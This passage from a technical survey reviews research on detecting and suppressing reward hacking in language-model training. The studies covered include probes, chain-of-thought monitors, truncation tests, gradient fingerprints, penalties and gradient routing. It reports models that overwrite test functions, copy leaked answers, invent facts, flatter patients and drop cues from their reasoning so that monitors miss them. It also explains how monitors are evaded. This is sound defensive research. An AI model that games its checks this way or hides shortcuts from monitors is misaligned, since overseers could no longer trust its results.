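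A panel of these judges would probably add little, because the three best agreed on 90.9% of their verdicts. This fits Kohli's finding that nine judges were worth about two independent ones. The scores are a poor guide to how current judges would do on real work, because the models date from January 2026 or earlier and invented transcripts may be harder or easier than real ones.

### Reading the written reasoning

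Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they act or answer. If a model plans a shortcut there, a monitor can read the plan even when the final code looks normal. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) made this approach prominent with an experiment on coding agents. Reading the agents' reasoning caught reward hacking far better than watching their actions alone, according to *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026).

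Newer monitors depend less on the reasoning. Khursheed and colleagues trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b in coding environments that rewarded hacking, then tested it on ImpossibleBench, where an agent can pass only by cheating. They gave three Claude models the transcripts, with or without the reasoning, and set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 2% of honest work. On short programming problems, all three caught most of the hacks, even without the reasoning, except in one case. Haiku 4.5, the smallest, did not catch most of the hacks without the reasoning when they came from models that had first been trained to follow written rules, including one against gaming evaluations.

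On larger software tasks, all three monitors caught a smaller share of these rule-trained models' hacks than of the original model's. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that the rule-trained models hacked on tasks where hacks are harder to recognise. If so, training against hacking can make the remaining hacks harder to catch without teaching the model to hide anything.

A model's final answer may also reveal less than its reasoning. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that pass each piece of text through the same layers several times. Monitors that saw only the actions did much worse than monitors that saw the reasoning. With more passes, one small model's final answers sometimes stopped mentioning a cue in the prompt that had influenced them, while its reasoning still mentioned it.

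Reading a model's reasoning can reveal a shortcut only if the reasoning contains the relevant steps in a form the monitor can follow. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls these conditions coverage and legibility. They are separate from faithfulness, which is whether the text reflects the process that produced the answer. A model can write a clear and complete argument to justify an answer it already had.

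Training on a flawed reward can remove information from a model's reasoning that a monitor needs to detect hacks. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes models that learned to hack on at least 59% of coding tasks, and on at least 93% of tasks that rewarded length or a judge's approval. Most errors by the monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, were missed hacks. On coding tasks, it did better when the reasoning stayed long and included a draft solution that it could check against the question than when the reasoning had shrunk to short, uninformative phrases.

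The damage is partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) argues that ordinary training does not reward models for preserving details that matter only to a monitor. In the paper's experiments, further training restored much of the lost information in models whose reasoning had become less useful after compression or training against a monitor. It also helped monitors predict the behaviour of undamaged models on three benchmarks.

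Reasoning monitors can also flag harmless reasoning. *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested six reasoning models and found that monitors often did this. When shortcuts are rare, that would produce many wrong flags, as in the base-rate example.

A model may write its plan down because it needs to or only because it tends to. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, points out that most evaluations do not separate the two. An experiment by Wang, Joshi and colleagues in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) suggests that this difference matters. They put the answers to mathematics problems in the prompts, either as a number, such as 12, or as a calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3. A monitor with 72 billion parameters caught models that used the calculations, because they worked them out in writing, but did poorly when models could copy the number.

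### Cutting the reasoning short

Wang and colleagues therefore devised a test that does not rely on the model mentioning the shortcut. It measures how much of the written reasoning the model needs before its answer passes. They hid the answer to each problem in the prompt as a question number. For example, question "24" asked how many irregular triangles one can form from the corners of a cube, and the answer is 24. The trained model answered 48 without the number, but when the number was included, it wrote what looked like ordinary reasoning and answered 24.

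The test cuts the reasoning off at several points and forces the model to answer immediately each time. In mathematics, it samples five answers at each cut and records how many pass the verifier. The results might look like this:

| Share of reasoning kept | Pass rate, honest solution | Pass rate, copied answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 60% |
| 25% | 0% | 100% |
| 50% | 20% | 100% |
| 75% | 40% | 100% |
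| 100% | 100% | 100% |

An honest solution needs most of its steps, so its pass rate stays low until most of them are included. A model that copies the answer has it from the start, regardless of what it writes afterwards. The test's score is the area under the curve of pass rates, which in this example is about 0.28 for the honest solution and 0.95 for the copied answer. The test flags an output that scores above the model's average score before reinforcement learning.

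Wang and colleagues labelled outputs as honest or not by replacing the hidden answer with a wrong one. If the model then failed a problem it had passed before, they counted the original pass as a shortcut. On mathematics, the truncation test reached an F1 near 1.0, while a 72-billion-parameter reasoning monitor levelled off near 0.7. On programming, the test scored 0.6 and a 32-billion-parameter monitor scored below 0.1. The truncation test still scored above 0.8 when only a quarter of the mathematics problems in training contained hidden answers. The monitors were Qwen2.5 models, which are now old, so stronger monitors might close part of the gap.

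The test can also detect flaws in a verifier. In another setting, the verifier accepted any negative number. Some models reasoned normally and then put a minus sign in front of the result, which the reasoning monitor rarely noticed. When the test forced these models to answer early, their answers were already negative and so passed.

Wang and colleagues also present the test as a way to discover unknown loopholes. They sorted outputs into two groups by score, and a language model that compared the groups correctly identified the question numbers as the loophole. But they had already told the model in its prompt that hacking cases typically have hints at the start of the question, so the result is weak evidence that the method would find a loophole nobody suspected.

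A model can pass early without taking a shortcut. A capable model may know the answer to an easy problem before it writes anything, and it can guess on multiple-choice questions. Some models keep writing long after they have found the answer, which raises their score even when they take no shortcut. The test can miss shortcuts if the model was already taking them before training, because this raises the threshold. The test cannot be used on a model that writes no reasoning, which was the case for one small coding model in these experiments.

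### Training a probe on internal activity

While a language model writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token, which is a word or part of a word. A probe looks for a pattern in these numbers. To train one, researchers collect outputs that they have labelled as honest or as shortcuts, record the model's internal activity during each, and fit a simple classifier that tells the two apart. One version from Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, gives each token a score:

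$$u_i = w^{\top} h_i + b$$

where $h_i$ is the normalised activity of two layers at token $i$, and $w$ and $b$ are the weights and constant that training sets. The output's score is the average of its eight highest token scores. Averaging over every token would dilute the evidence if the shortcut took up only a few of them.

Jiang and colleagues collected 173,561 attempts at programming problems by Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model. In some prompts, they told the model to pass the tests by any means necessary, and in others, that printing the expected outputs counted as success. An LLM judge with access to hidden tests, which the monitors did not have, labelled most of the attempts. A person, with some help from a language model, checked 305 of the labels and agreed with 97.0% of them.

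They compared monitors on problems not used in training, measuring the probability that a monitor scores a shortcut higher than an honest attempt at the same problem. A result of 0.5 is chance. Comparing attempts at the same problem prevents a monitor from doing well just by learning which problems are easy to exploit.

| Monitor | Probability of ranking the shortcut higher |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B as an LLM judge | 0.785 |
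| Simple statistics about the final code and tests | 0.985 |
| Probe on activity while the model writes | 0.987 |
| Probe on activity after a question about honesty | 0.990–0.993 |
| Probes during writing combined with the statistics | 0.997 |

The combined monitor caught 99% of shortcuts with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The statistics alone did almost as well as the probe alone, so a suitable program could detect most of these shortcuts from the files. The probe's clearest advantage is that it can work before the model has finished. It still ranked shortcuts correctly with a probability of 0.949 when the model was three-quarters of the way through the last round of writing.

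Qwen3-8B took shortcuts in 0.9% of 4,000 attempts when it was not encouraged to cheat. If the combined monitor kept its 99% recall and 1% false-alarm rate on such attempts, just under half of those it flagged would actually contain shortcuts.

A monitor's accuracy also depends on how its training examples are labelled. If researchers label only successful exploits as shortcuts, an attempt where the agent deletes one failing test but still fails another counts as honest. When Jiang and colleagues trained monitors on such labels, most rated shortcut attempts as less suspicious than honest work on problems where the agent could edit the tests. Labelling all shortcut attempts as shortcuts, whether or not they succeeded, removed the problem.

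Probes that detect known shortcuts well may do worse on new ones. When Jiang and colleagues left one family of shortcuts out of training, the probes still ranked shortcuts in the solution file correctly with a probability of 0.99, but the probability was between 0.76 and 0.82 for tampering with tests. In a different coding environment, the probe that had done best in selection tests scored 0.634, while one they had rejected scored 0.917. A developer who chose a probe by its results on familiar shortcuts could therefore have picked the worse one for unfamiliar shortcuts.

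A probe can itself learn a spurious feature. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, give the example of training sentences in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that activates on these sentences could represent either property, and more sentences of the same kind would not show which. Similarly, if every labelled shortcut involves an edited test file, a probe may learn to detect any edit to a test file, including a legitimate repair.

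All of these figures also apply only to models that have not been trained to avoid the monitor. According to *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, a monitor's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it works once it is used to penalise the model.

### Comparing gradients

Gradient fingerprints use the model's internals without training a classifier on thousands of labelled examples. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) take an output the model has written and calculate how the model's parameters would have to change to make that output more likely. Two outputs can read alike but require different changes if the model produced them in different ways.

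The method works in four steps:

1. It selects the five layers that transform the model's internal activity most and adds a small set of adjustable parameters, $\phi$, to each.
2. For a prompt $x$ and output $y$, it computes the gradient $g = \nabla_\phi \mathcal{L}(y \mid x)$, where the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is lower when the model finds $y$ more probable.
3. It compresses $g$ with a fixed random matrix and scales the result to length 1. This is the fingerprint.
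4. It sorts the fingerprints of many outputs into two clusters. An expert reads the 16 outputs nearest the centre of each cluster and decides which cluster contains the shortcuts.

A new output then gets a score based on which centre its fingerprint is closer to. In the experiments, strong language models replaced the expert and looked for suspicious patterns in the reasoning, without any information about the loopholes.

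On programming problems with a leaked solution, the fingerprints reached an F1 of around 0.8, compared with about 0.6 for the truncation test and 0.1 for a reasoning monitor. On multiple-choice logic questions, where the shortcut was to guess, the scores were about 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, in the same order. In mathematics, the fingerprints reliably detected copied answers from the earliest checkpoints, when the truncation test reached at most 0.53. The comparison somewhat favours the fingerprints, because they used 32 inspected outputs per data set and the other two methods used none.

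The labels are also less certain for the logic questions. Wang, Pham and colleagues used the test with wrong hints for mathematics and programming, but for logic they used GPT-5 to judge whether the reasoning supported the chosen answer. A model can reason badly without guessing, so this label can include bad reasoning as well as the intended shortcut.

The fingerprints became less accurate once shortcuts made up more than 90% of the outputs, because the clustering method tends to form groups of similar size and so puts some shortcuts in the honest group. The fingerprints are therefore more useful as an early warning than for finding the few honest outputs in a run where most are already shortcuts.

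### Reading the log of a whole training run

Some shortcuts become visible only when answers from different points in training are compared. A single medical answer that ends with self-praise may look normal, but if almost no answers did this at the start of training and most do 400 steps later, the reward is probably encouraging it.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent that searches training logs for such changes. They tested it on the six training runs mentioned earlier, in which a model learned to exploit a bias planted in a judge. The reward was the ordinary judge's score plus a bonus for a planted feature, such as self-praise or certain words. The researchers recorded the two parts separately, so they could see when the model began to collect the bonus at the expense of quality.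 They counted hacking as starting at the first step where both the average bonus and the share of high-scoring outputs with the feature passed set thresholds. Changing the thresholds moved the starting point by as much as 142 steps in one run, so they also gave a range for each one.

The agent saw the prompts, outputs, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compared early outputs with late ones, proposed a shortcut, and wrote code to count how often it appeared. The agent then narrowed down the step at which the count began to rise, and read high-scoring outputs from around that step to check its explanation.

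The best version's estimates of when hacking began differed from the reference onset by an average of 20 steps, in runs where hacking began between steps 68 and 478. Its largest error was 82 steps, but that estimate was still within the range for the run. General coding agents given the same logs were off by averages of 33 to 70 steps. Two monitors that judged each step's reasoning separately found no hacking in three of the six runs, and access to the scores did not help.

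All six runs contained hacking, so these errors do not measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a run without it. Training without hacking also changes a model's style, and a search that compares enough features will find some that became more common. Each run had only one planted bias, whereas a real judge may have several that a model exploits at once.

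## Penalising detected shortcuts during training

A monitor's flags affect training only when the training program acts on them. They are less reliable than the audits in projected audit correction, which reveal whether an output is correct. Any action against flagged rollouts therefore also affects those that the monitor flagged by mistake.

The training program can subtract reward from a flagged rollout, drop it from the update, or keep it but shrink its weight. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a programming problem, where passing the tests earns 3 points and code that compiles earns 0.5. One attempt solves the problem, another passes through a shortcut, and the other six compile but fail. The monitor flags only the shortcut. GRPO then produces these advantages:

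| Action on the flagged rollout | Real solution | Shortcut | Each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Subtract 3 points | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Drop it | +2.45 | No update | −0.41 |
| Shrink its weight to a quarter | +1.73 | +0.43 | −0.58 |

The penalty scores the shortcut as a failure, so training discourages it. Dropping the rollout only stops training from encouraging the shortcut. If the rollout is instead kept at a quarter of its weight, training still encourages the shortcut, but more slowly. If no attempt had solved the problem, a penalty of 3 would not discourage the shortcut, which is why Li and colleagues used a harsher one.

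### Three tasks with a loophole

Wong, Engels and Nanda tested penalties and dropping in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on three tasks without written reasoning. Each task has a loophole that the model finds without any hint in the prompt that it should cheat or earlier training on examples of cheating.

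- In the coding task, the model solves medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a collection of programming puzzles. The rewards are the ones in the example above. The prompt names the function that will run the tests, and the model can write its own function with that name, which replaces the real one.
- In the medical task, the model answers a patient's question, which ends by suggesting a diagnosis. Half of the suggestions are wrong. Agreeing with a physician's reference answer earns 1 point, and agreeing with a wrong suggestion earns 0.5.
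- In the biography task, the model writes a paragraph about a famous person. The reward adds up scores for detail, correctness and quality, but detail counts double. The model can raise its reward by inventing facts.

Each setting had ten runs with different random seeds. Coding runs lasted 400 steps. A run counted as hacking if shortcuts came to outnumber correct answers or the share of correct answers fell below half its starting level.

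The first two monitors were simple. One was a probe trained on examples of deception and sycophancy from other data sets. The other was an LLM judge, Qwen3 235B, whose instructions described reward hacking in general but did not mention the loophole. In the coding task, a flagged rollout lost 3 points, as much as it could earn by passing the tests.

Most coding runs still ended in hacking despite the simple penalties, whichever monitor was used. The models trained with the judge solved slightly more problems than the untrained model, but far fewer than models trained on a version of the task without the loophole. The models trained with the probe solved slightly fewer than the untrained model.

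Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors with random errors by taking the correct label for each rollout and flipping some at random, so that 90%, 70% or 50% were right. The 90% and 70% monitors matched or beat the probe and the judge at preventing hacking and improving real performance, even though the probe and the judge were at least as accurate. This fits the training experiments with flawed verifiers, in which random errors did much less harm than errors a model could trigger. A monitor used as a penalty can also lose accuracy as the model adapts to it, as Baker and colleagues had already observed with reasoning monitors.

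### When the shortcut stops paying

The rewards in the coding task show how accurate a monitor with random errors has to be. A successful shortcut earns 3.5 points, and a 90% accurate monitor takes 3 of them away nine times out of ten. By the time hacking breaks out, an honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time, and the monitor wrongly penalises one honest attempt in ten. On average, they earn:

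$$\text{shortcut} = 3.5 - 0.9 \times 3 = 0.8$$

$$\text{honest attempt} = 0.5 + 0.35 \times 3 - 0.1 \times 3 = 1.25$$

Wong and colleagues give the same two totals. They mention false alarms only on correct attempts, but if those were the only false alarms, an honest attempt would be worth about 1.45. The figure of 1.25 requires false alarms on 10% of all honest attempts, including failed ones, which is what random errors produce.

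If the monitor has accuracy $a$ and the model solves a share $s$ of problems, the shortcut is worth $3.5 - 3a$ and an honest attempt $0.5 + 3s - 3(1-a)$. The honest attempt is worth more when

$$a > 1 - \frac{s}{2}$$

At a solve rate of 35%, a monitor must be 82.5% accurate for honesty to score as well as the shortcut. A 90% accurate monitor exceeds this threshold, but with a 70% accurate one, the shortcut scores 1.4 points and honesty scores 0.65.

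These averages can mislead because GRPO compares attempts at the same prompt, and the monitor accuracy required depends on how often the model succeeds at that prompt. An accuracy of 60% is enough where the model succeeds 80% of the time, but the formula requires more than 100% where it never succeeds. On those prompts, the 90% accurate monitor leaves the shortcut with 0.8 points and an honest failure with 0.2, so training still favours the shortcut. For the honest failure to score higher, the penalty would have to exceed 3.75 points with this monitor, or 7.5 with a 70% accurate one.

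In an earlier post on the same coding task, *Steering RL Training*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) reached a similar conclusion from a run in which a penalty based on a 90% accurate simulated monitor failed. It failed because the shortcuts the monitor missed earned so much reward. They recommend a penalty large enough that a shortcut earns less on average than an ordinary wrong answer.

The same arithmetic applies to real monitors if their recall and false-alarm rate are treated separately. With a penalty of 3, an honest attempt has a higher expected reward than a shortcut when recall minus the false-alarm rate exceeds $1 - s$, where $s$ is the solve rate. At a solve rate of 35%, that threshold is 65 percentage points. On responses collected before the monitored runs, the judge had a recall of 67.3% and a false-alarm rate of 3.5%, a difference of 63.8 points. The probe had 51% and 9.6%, a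 difference of about 41 points. The judge fell just short of the threshold and the probe fell well short, even before the model had adapted to either.

The calculation does not explain all the results. The 70% accurate simulated monitor has a difference of only 40 points, yet it did at least as well as the probe and the judge. In the earlier post, the only penalty run that ended with more than 20% hacking used the 90% accurate monitor, not the 70% accurate one. Each of these two monitors had only three runs, so this may be chance. The formula also assumes that the model can already produce the shortcut whenever doing so raises its reward. Before training, Qwen3-4B used or attempted the shortcut in only 0.09% of responses, so a monitor that catches most of the early cases may stop the model from learning it.

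### Higher recall, stronger judges and easier problems

A developer can raise a monitor's recall by lowering the score at which it flags a rollout. For the probe in the coding task, one such change raised recall from 51% to 88% but also raised false alarms from 9.6% to 39.7%. Wong and colleagues found that higher recall and larger penalties both reduced the number of runs in which the model hacked. Small or rare penalties did not reduce hacking.

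A penalty can also be too large. In one setting, the penalty increased with the probe's score and could reach twice the reward for passing the tests. In 40% of those runs, the model almost entirely stopped producing correct answers, because the penalty made up so much of the reward that little of the training signal still depended on solving the problem.

Stronger judges also helped, although accuracy and recall on a fixed test set did not predict this. Qwen3 235B and the more capable GLM 5.1 had almost the same accuracy (85.7% and 85.2%) and the same recall (67%). But models penalised by GLM 5.1 hacked less, and they solved 19.4% of the test problems after training, compared with 12.7% for models penalised by Qwen3 235B. Letting the judges reason before giving a score made Qwen3 235B more accurate at the end of training but made GLM 5.1 less accurate.

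The third change was to make the problems easier. The model initially solved 20% of the standard training set. Wong and colleagues made an easier set of the same size, of which it initially solved 49%. Without any monitor, the model hacked in all ten runs on the standard set but in only 60% of runs on the easier set, where hacking also began about 70 steps later on average. Continuing the easier runs to 800 steps made almost no difference, so the easier problems did not merely delay the shortcut. Easier problems also made hacking less likely in monitored runs. By the break-even formula, raising the initial solve rate from 20% to 49% lowers the accuracy that a monitor needs from 90% to 75.5%.

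That formula cannot explain the benefit seen without a monitor, because an unpenalised shortcut still receives at least as much reward as a real solution. The benefit probably arises because GRPO reinforces a shortcut less strongly when more of the other attempts pass.

*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) tested this more directly on a very similar coding task. With easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never switched to hacking, while Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer, still switched. The researchers then limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, and both models began hacking earlier as the limit was lowered from 50 to 10. The problems stayed the same, so this is good evidence that scarce rewards for correct solutions push models towards the shortcut.

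### Whether to penalise or drop

Dropping flagged rollouts is attractive when a monitor makes many false alarms, because it wastes honest rollouts but does not punish them. *Steering RL Training* compared dropping with penalties in 200-step runs, with three runs per setting. With equally accurate monitors, models trained with dropping scored 2.3 percentage points higher on real problems than those trained with penalties.

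Penalties prevented hacking better than dropping did. Across all the monitors, hacking ended above 20% in four runs with dropping and in one with a penalty. The difference was clearest with a weak judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which was right only about half the time during training but flagged roughly 85% to 95% of the shortcuts. Penalties based on this judge gave considerable protection, whereas the model learned to hack in two of the three runs with dropping. Both methods clearly reduced the model's real performance when used with this judge.

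Dropping flagged rollouts can fail by removing too many. In one run, a probe flagged more than half of all rollouts. The few shortcuts it missed made up a large part of what remained, and most of the other remaining rollouts had failed, so training strongly reinforced the shortcuts.

The later paper nevertheless recommends dropping rollouts that a probe flags. Two differences between the experiments probably explain the change. The earlier probe was trained on examples of this shortcut, while the main probe in the later paper was trained on unrelated deception. The later runs were also twice as long, which gave the model more time to adapt. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on examples from the coding task itself, penalties worked well again.

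Dropping rollouts flagged by the less specific probe offered some protection against adaptation, but in some runs the model still hacked in ways the probe had missed from the start. Dropping rollouts flagged by judges brought no benefit. Even with perfect labels, the model hacked in four of ten runs.

The conclusions became more cautious as the experiments grew. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026), which used only the coding and medical tasks, reported that the best interventions matched training without a loophole and did not significantly increase hacking. The larger study concluded that none of its methods fully prevented hacking without affecting performance.

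### The same changes in medicine and biography

Wong and colleagues then applied the lessons from the coding task to the other two tasks. They lowered the monitors' thresholds, replaced some hard prompts with easier ones, and used a stronger judge. When the monitor was a probe, they also dropped flagged rollouts.

In the medical task, the simple probe did not reduce sycophancy, and the simple judge reduced it somewhat. With the changes, the share of answers that followed a patient's wrong suggestion was 22.4 percentage points lower with the probe, and 23.2 points lower with the judge, than with unmonitored training. Both shares were near the rate for models trained without the loophole. Performance on questions with no suggested diagnosis fell by 1.2 points with the probe and did not fall with the judge.

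The harm was surprisingly small given how many false alarms the improved probe made. In tests before training, it flagged 75% of the sycophantic answers and 48% of the honest ones, compared with 18% and 10% for its predecessor. Losing nearly half of the honest answers seems to do little harm if training drops them without a penalty and enough remain to learn from.

The biography task gave a much less even result. The improved judge cut the share of biographies that counted as hacks by 86.2 points, and the improved probe cut it by only 9. A biography counted as a hack if it scored above 0.70 for detail and below 0.20 for correctness, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The average scores show what the models learned instead:

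| Training on the biography task | Detail | Correctness | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Without the loophole | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| With the loophole, no monitor | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Simple judge | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Improved judge | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Simple probe | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Improved probe | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.37 |

Penalising invented detail with the improved judge made the model more accurate than it was before training. But its correctness score rose by only 0.09, compared with 0.26 when there was no loophole. Counting hacked biographies would miss this gap, so the judge would appear to have solved the problem.

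The overall performance score, which adds the three scores and subtracts a penalty for overly simple writing, is misleading in the other direction. The improved judge reduced it from 1.46 to 1.25, but most of the unmonitored model's 1.46 came from detail that the checker could not confirm.

The probe's failure also shows that its results depended heavily on the test examples. It recognised 68% of the hacked biographies in a set collected to test it, but only about 30% of those that appeared as hacking became established during training. In this task, using easier prompts and dropping flagged rollouts made the probe slightly less effective, so the advice from the coding task does not always apply. The thresholds for both new tasks also relied on labelled examples of the shortcut, which a developer who has not yet discovered the loophole would not have.

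### A penalty based on known shortcuts

Penalising shortcuts is much easier when the training program can identify every one. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied arithmetic puzzles in which a model must reach a target using each of several numbers once. The model returns both its solution and the file that tests it. A wrong answer can pass only if the model has edited the test or the puzzle, so comparing the files with the originals is enough to detect the shortcut.

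They began with Qwen2.5-7B after it had learned from about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model, 1.2% of which cheated. Ordinary reinforcement learning then raised its cheating rate to 96%. In the penalised runs, the rewards were:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct solution that passes | 1 |
| Shortcut that passes | $1 - p$ |
| Failure | 0 |

The researchers tried $p$ values of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. All three reduced cheating to below 20%, and larger penalties reduced it more, while the share of puzzles the model really solved kept rising. Even with the largest penalty, a shortcut still earns 0.25, which is more than a failure earns. The penalties probably worked because the model could learn to solve most of the puzzles, and a solution earns more than a penalised shortcut. This would be much harder in the LeetCode task, where the solve rate is lower.

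Penalising edits to a puzzle's files during training also reduced a different kind of shortcut on tasks that were not part of training. Khalifa and colleagues gave the models programming problems with a few visible tests, which the models could cheat on by copying the expected answers into the program. Among HumanEval solutions that passed the visible tests, 38% contained copied answers when training had no penalty and 15% when it had the largest one. On LeetCode problems, the share fell from 14% to 3%.

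Even after training with the largest penalty, Qwen2.5-7B cheated five times as often in such solutions on HumanEval as it had before any of this training, when the rate was 3%. An LLM judge identified the cheating, and it agreed only moderately with human labels for some models, so the exact rates are uncertain.

Forbidding cheating in the prompt reduced it faster than a penalty did but hurt the model's real performance. The share of puzzles solved fell to zero under a strict ban and was near 40% under a milder one. Removing the cheating examples before reinforcement learning worked better than any penalty, keeping cheating near zero while the model solved about 78% of the puzzles.

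### When the monitor recognises only some shortcuts

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, used the same kind of puzzle to study a monitor that flagged every case where Qwen3-8B replaced the test with one that always passes, but no other shortcut. Penalising the flagged rollouts eliminated that behaviour, but the model learned another shortcut, which it used undetected on about 26% of the puzzles. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference.

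A larger penalty cannot solve this problem, because it never applies to the rollouts that the monitor misses. Ward and colleagues therefore left the reward alone and used the flags to decide which parts of the model should learn. Their method adds two sets of new parameters, one to keep and one to discard:

1. Both sets are active while the model attempts the puzzles.
2. Rollouts without a flag update both sets.
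3. Flagged rollouts update only the set to discard, and do so with twice the usual strength.
4. In parallel, the model trains on a separate task that has no loophole, with only the set to keep switched on.
5. After training, the developer removes the set to discard.

The model can cheat freely during training, and in these runs it replaced the test in up to 38% of rollouts. After the removal, it took almost no shortcuts of any kind. On puzzles without the loophole, its solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before reinforcement learning, on par with the best of the other methods.

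Much of the improvement came from the flags. When the researchers added and removed the same parameters but ignored the monitor, the model still cheated on about 22% of puzzles. The method works partly because avoiding a flag earns no extra reward, so unflagged shortcuts never become common. But it needs a related task without a loophole, and a developer may not be able to build one for the work that matters.

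### Weighting rollouts by internal activity

Wu and Tang used the model's internal activity to adjust the reward of each rollout. They wrote pairs of similar sentences about subjects other than programming. In one pair, a worker is rewarded for closing support tickets. One sentence describes a plan to close them without fixing anything, and the other describes a plan to fix the underlying problem. They averaged the difference in the model's activity between the two kinds of sentence to get a "shortcut direction". A rollout's shortcut score is how far the model's activity during that rollout points in this direction.

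The method, which they call advantage modification, compares the scores within each GRPO group. A rollout with an above-average score has its reward changed from $r$ to

$$r' = r\,\bigl(1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z)\bigr)$$

where $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which its score exceeds the group's average, $\sigma(z)$ is a function that rises from 0.5 towards 1 as $z$ increases, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Other rollouts keep their full reward. GRPO then calculates the advantages from the changed rewards.

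Wu and Tang call this a discount, but at the strength they chose it is a penalty. Take a shortcut that earns 3.5 points and has $z = 1$, where $\sigma(z)$ is about 0.73. With $\alpha = 1$, its reward falls to 0.94 points, which is still more than the 0.5 for an ordinary failure. With $\alpha = 2$, its reward falls to −1.62. This probably explains why Phi-4-mini hacked 84.0% of the time at the lower strength but only 24.9% at the higher one. A second version of the method, which subtracts $\alpha z$ points instead, was less effective. At $\alpha = 2$, it leaves the same shortcut with 1.5 points, again more than an ordinary failure earns.

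The table gives the results for Phi-4-mini. The researchers measured hacking on problems where the model could replace the tests, and real performance on problems where it could not.

| Training | Hack rate | LeetCode problems solved | HumanEval problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loophole, no intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% | 57.3% |
| Penalty from an LLM judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 61.2% |
| Advantage modification, subtracting points | 64.8% | 4.2% | 58.9% |
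| Advantage modification, multiplying the reward | 24.9% | 12.0% | 65.2% |
| No loophole, no intervention | 2.5% | 15.2% | 68.2% |

The judge was Claude Haiku 4.5, and its instructions did not describe the loophole. Its penalty reduced hacking nearly as much as the best version of advantage modification, but the model trained with that penalty solved a third fewer LeetCode problems.

The comparison somewhat favours advantage modification, because the researchers chose its strength using results for Phi-4-mini. But the multiplying version also reduced hacking in other models, from 78.9% to 15.1% in Llama-3.2-3B and from 79.0% to 18.1% in Qwen3-4B.

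Because each score is relative to its group, some rollouts will score above average even when none takes a shortcut. At $\alpha = 2$, any of these that is correct loses its entire reward or more. Still, the method made little difference when Phi-4-mini trained without the loophole; the model solved 15.0% of the LeetCode problems with the method and 15.2% without it. When the loophole was open, Phi-4-mini solved only 12.0% even with the best version of the method, and it still took the shortcut about ten times as often as a model trained without the loophole.

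## Changing the verifier or the training data so that the shortcut no longer pays

How well a penalty on flagged rollouts works depends on how well the monitor detects shortcuts. Developers can instead change the reward or the training data so that a shortcut no longer earns more reward than a real solution, even if nobody catches it in a particular rollout. Helff and colleagues did this by rewarding only answers that still worked after they renamed the trains. They had to know that the names are irrelevant, and other remedies of this kind also depend on the designer's knowledge.

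An early one, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), asks for a lot. Sagawa and colleagues developed it for neural networks in 2019 to deal with spurious features. Suppose 950 of 1,000 training pictures show cows on grass or camels on sand, and the other 50 show the reverse. A model that goes by the background errs on 5% of the pictures. A model that goes by the animal's shape errs on 8% of every kind of picture, because some animals are hard to make out. Ordinary training minimises the average error, so it favours the background. Group DRO sorts the pictures into four groups by animal and background. In the notation of *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which extends the idea to AI agents, it then minimises

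$$R_{\max}(\theta) = \max_{g} R_g(\theta)$$

where $R_g$ is the average loss in group $g$ and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The background rule gets every cow on sand wrong, so its worst-group error is 100%. The shape rule's is still 8%, and it wins.

Someone has to name the spurious feature and record it for every training picture before group DRO can form its groups, so the method offers no protection against a feature that nobody recorded. Invariant risk minimisation needs only a record of the environment each picture came from. Group DRO also does little for a large network that memorises its training pictures, because the loss is then near zero in every group. Sagawa and colleagues had to combine it with strong regularisation, which limits how closely the network fits the data.

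### A critic that argues against the answer

A second model that looks for mistakes might expose a shortcut that the designer never thought of. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an LLM judge supplies the reward. They turned it into a game:

1. A generator solves a mathematics problem and presents its solution.
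2. A critic reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. A weaker judge, which does not change during training, reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The generator's reward is the share of votes in its favour, $r$, and the critic's is $1 - r$.

If six of the eight votes favour the generator, it scores 0.75 and the critic scores 0.25. The same model plays both roles with different prompts, and training updates it on both. The baseline has no critic, so the judge receives only the solution.

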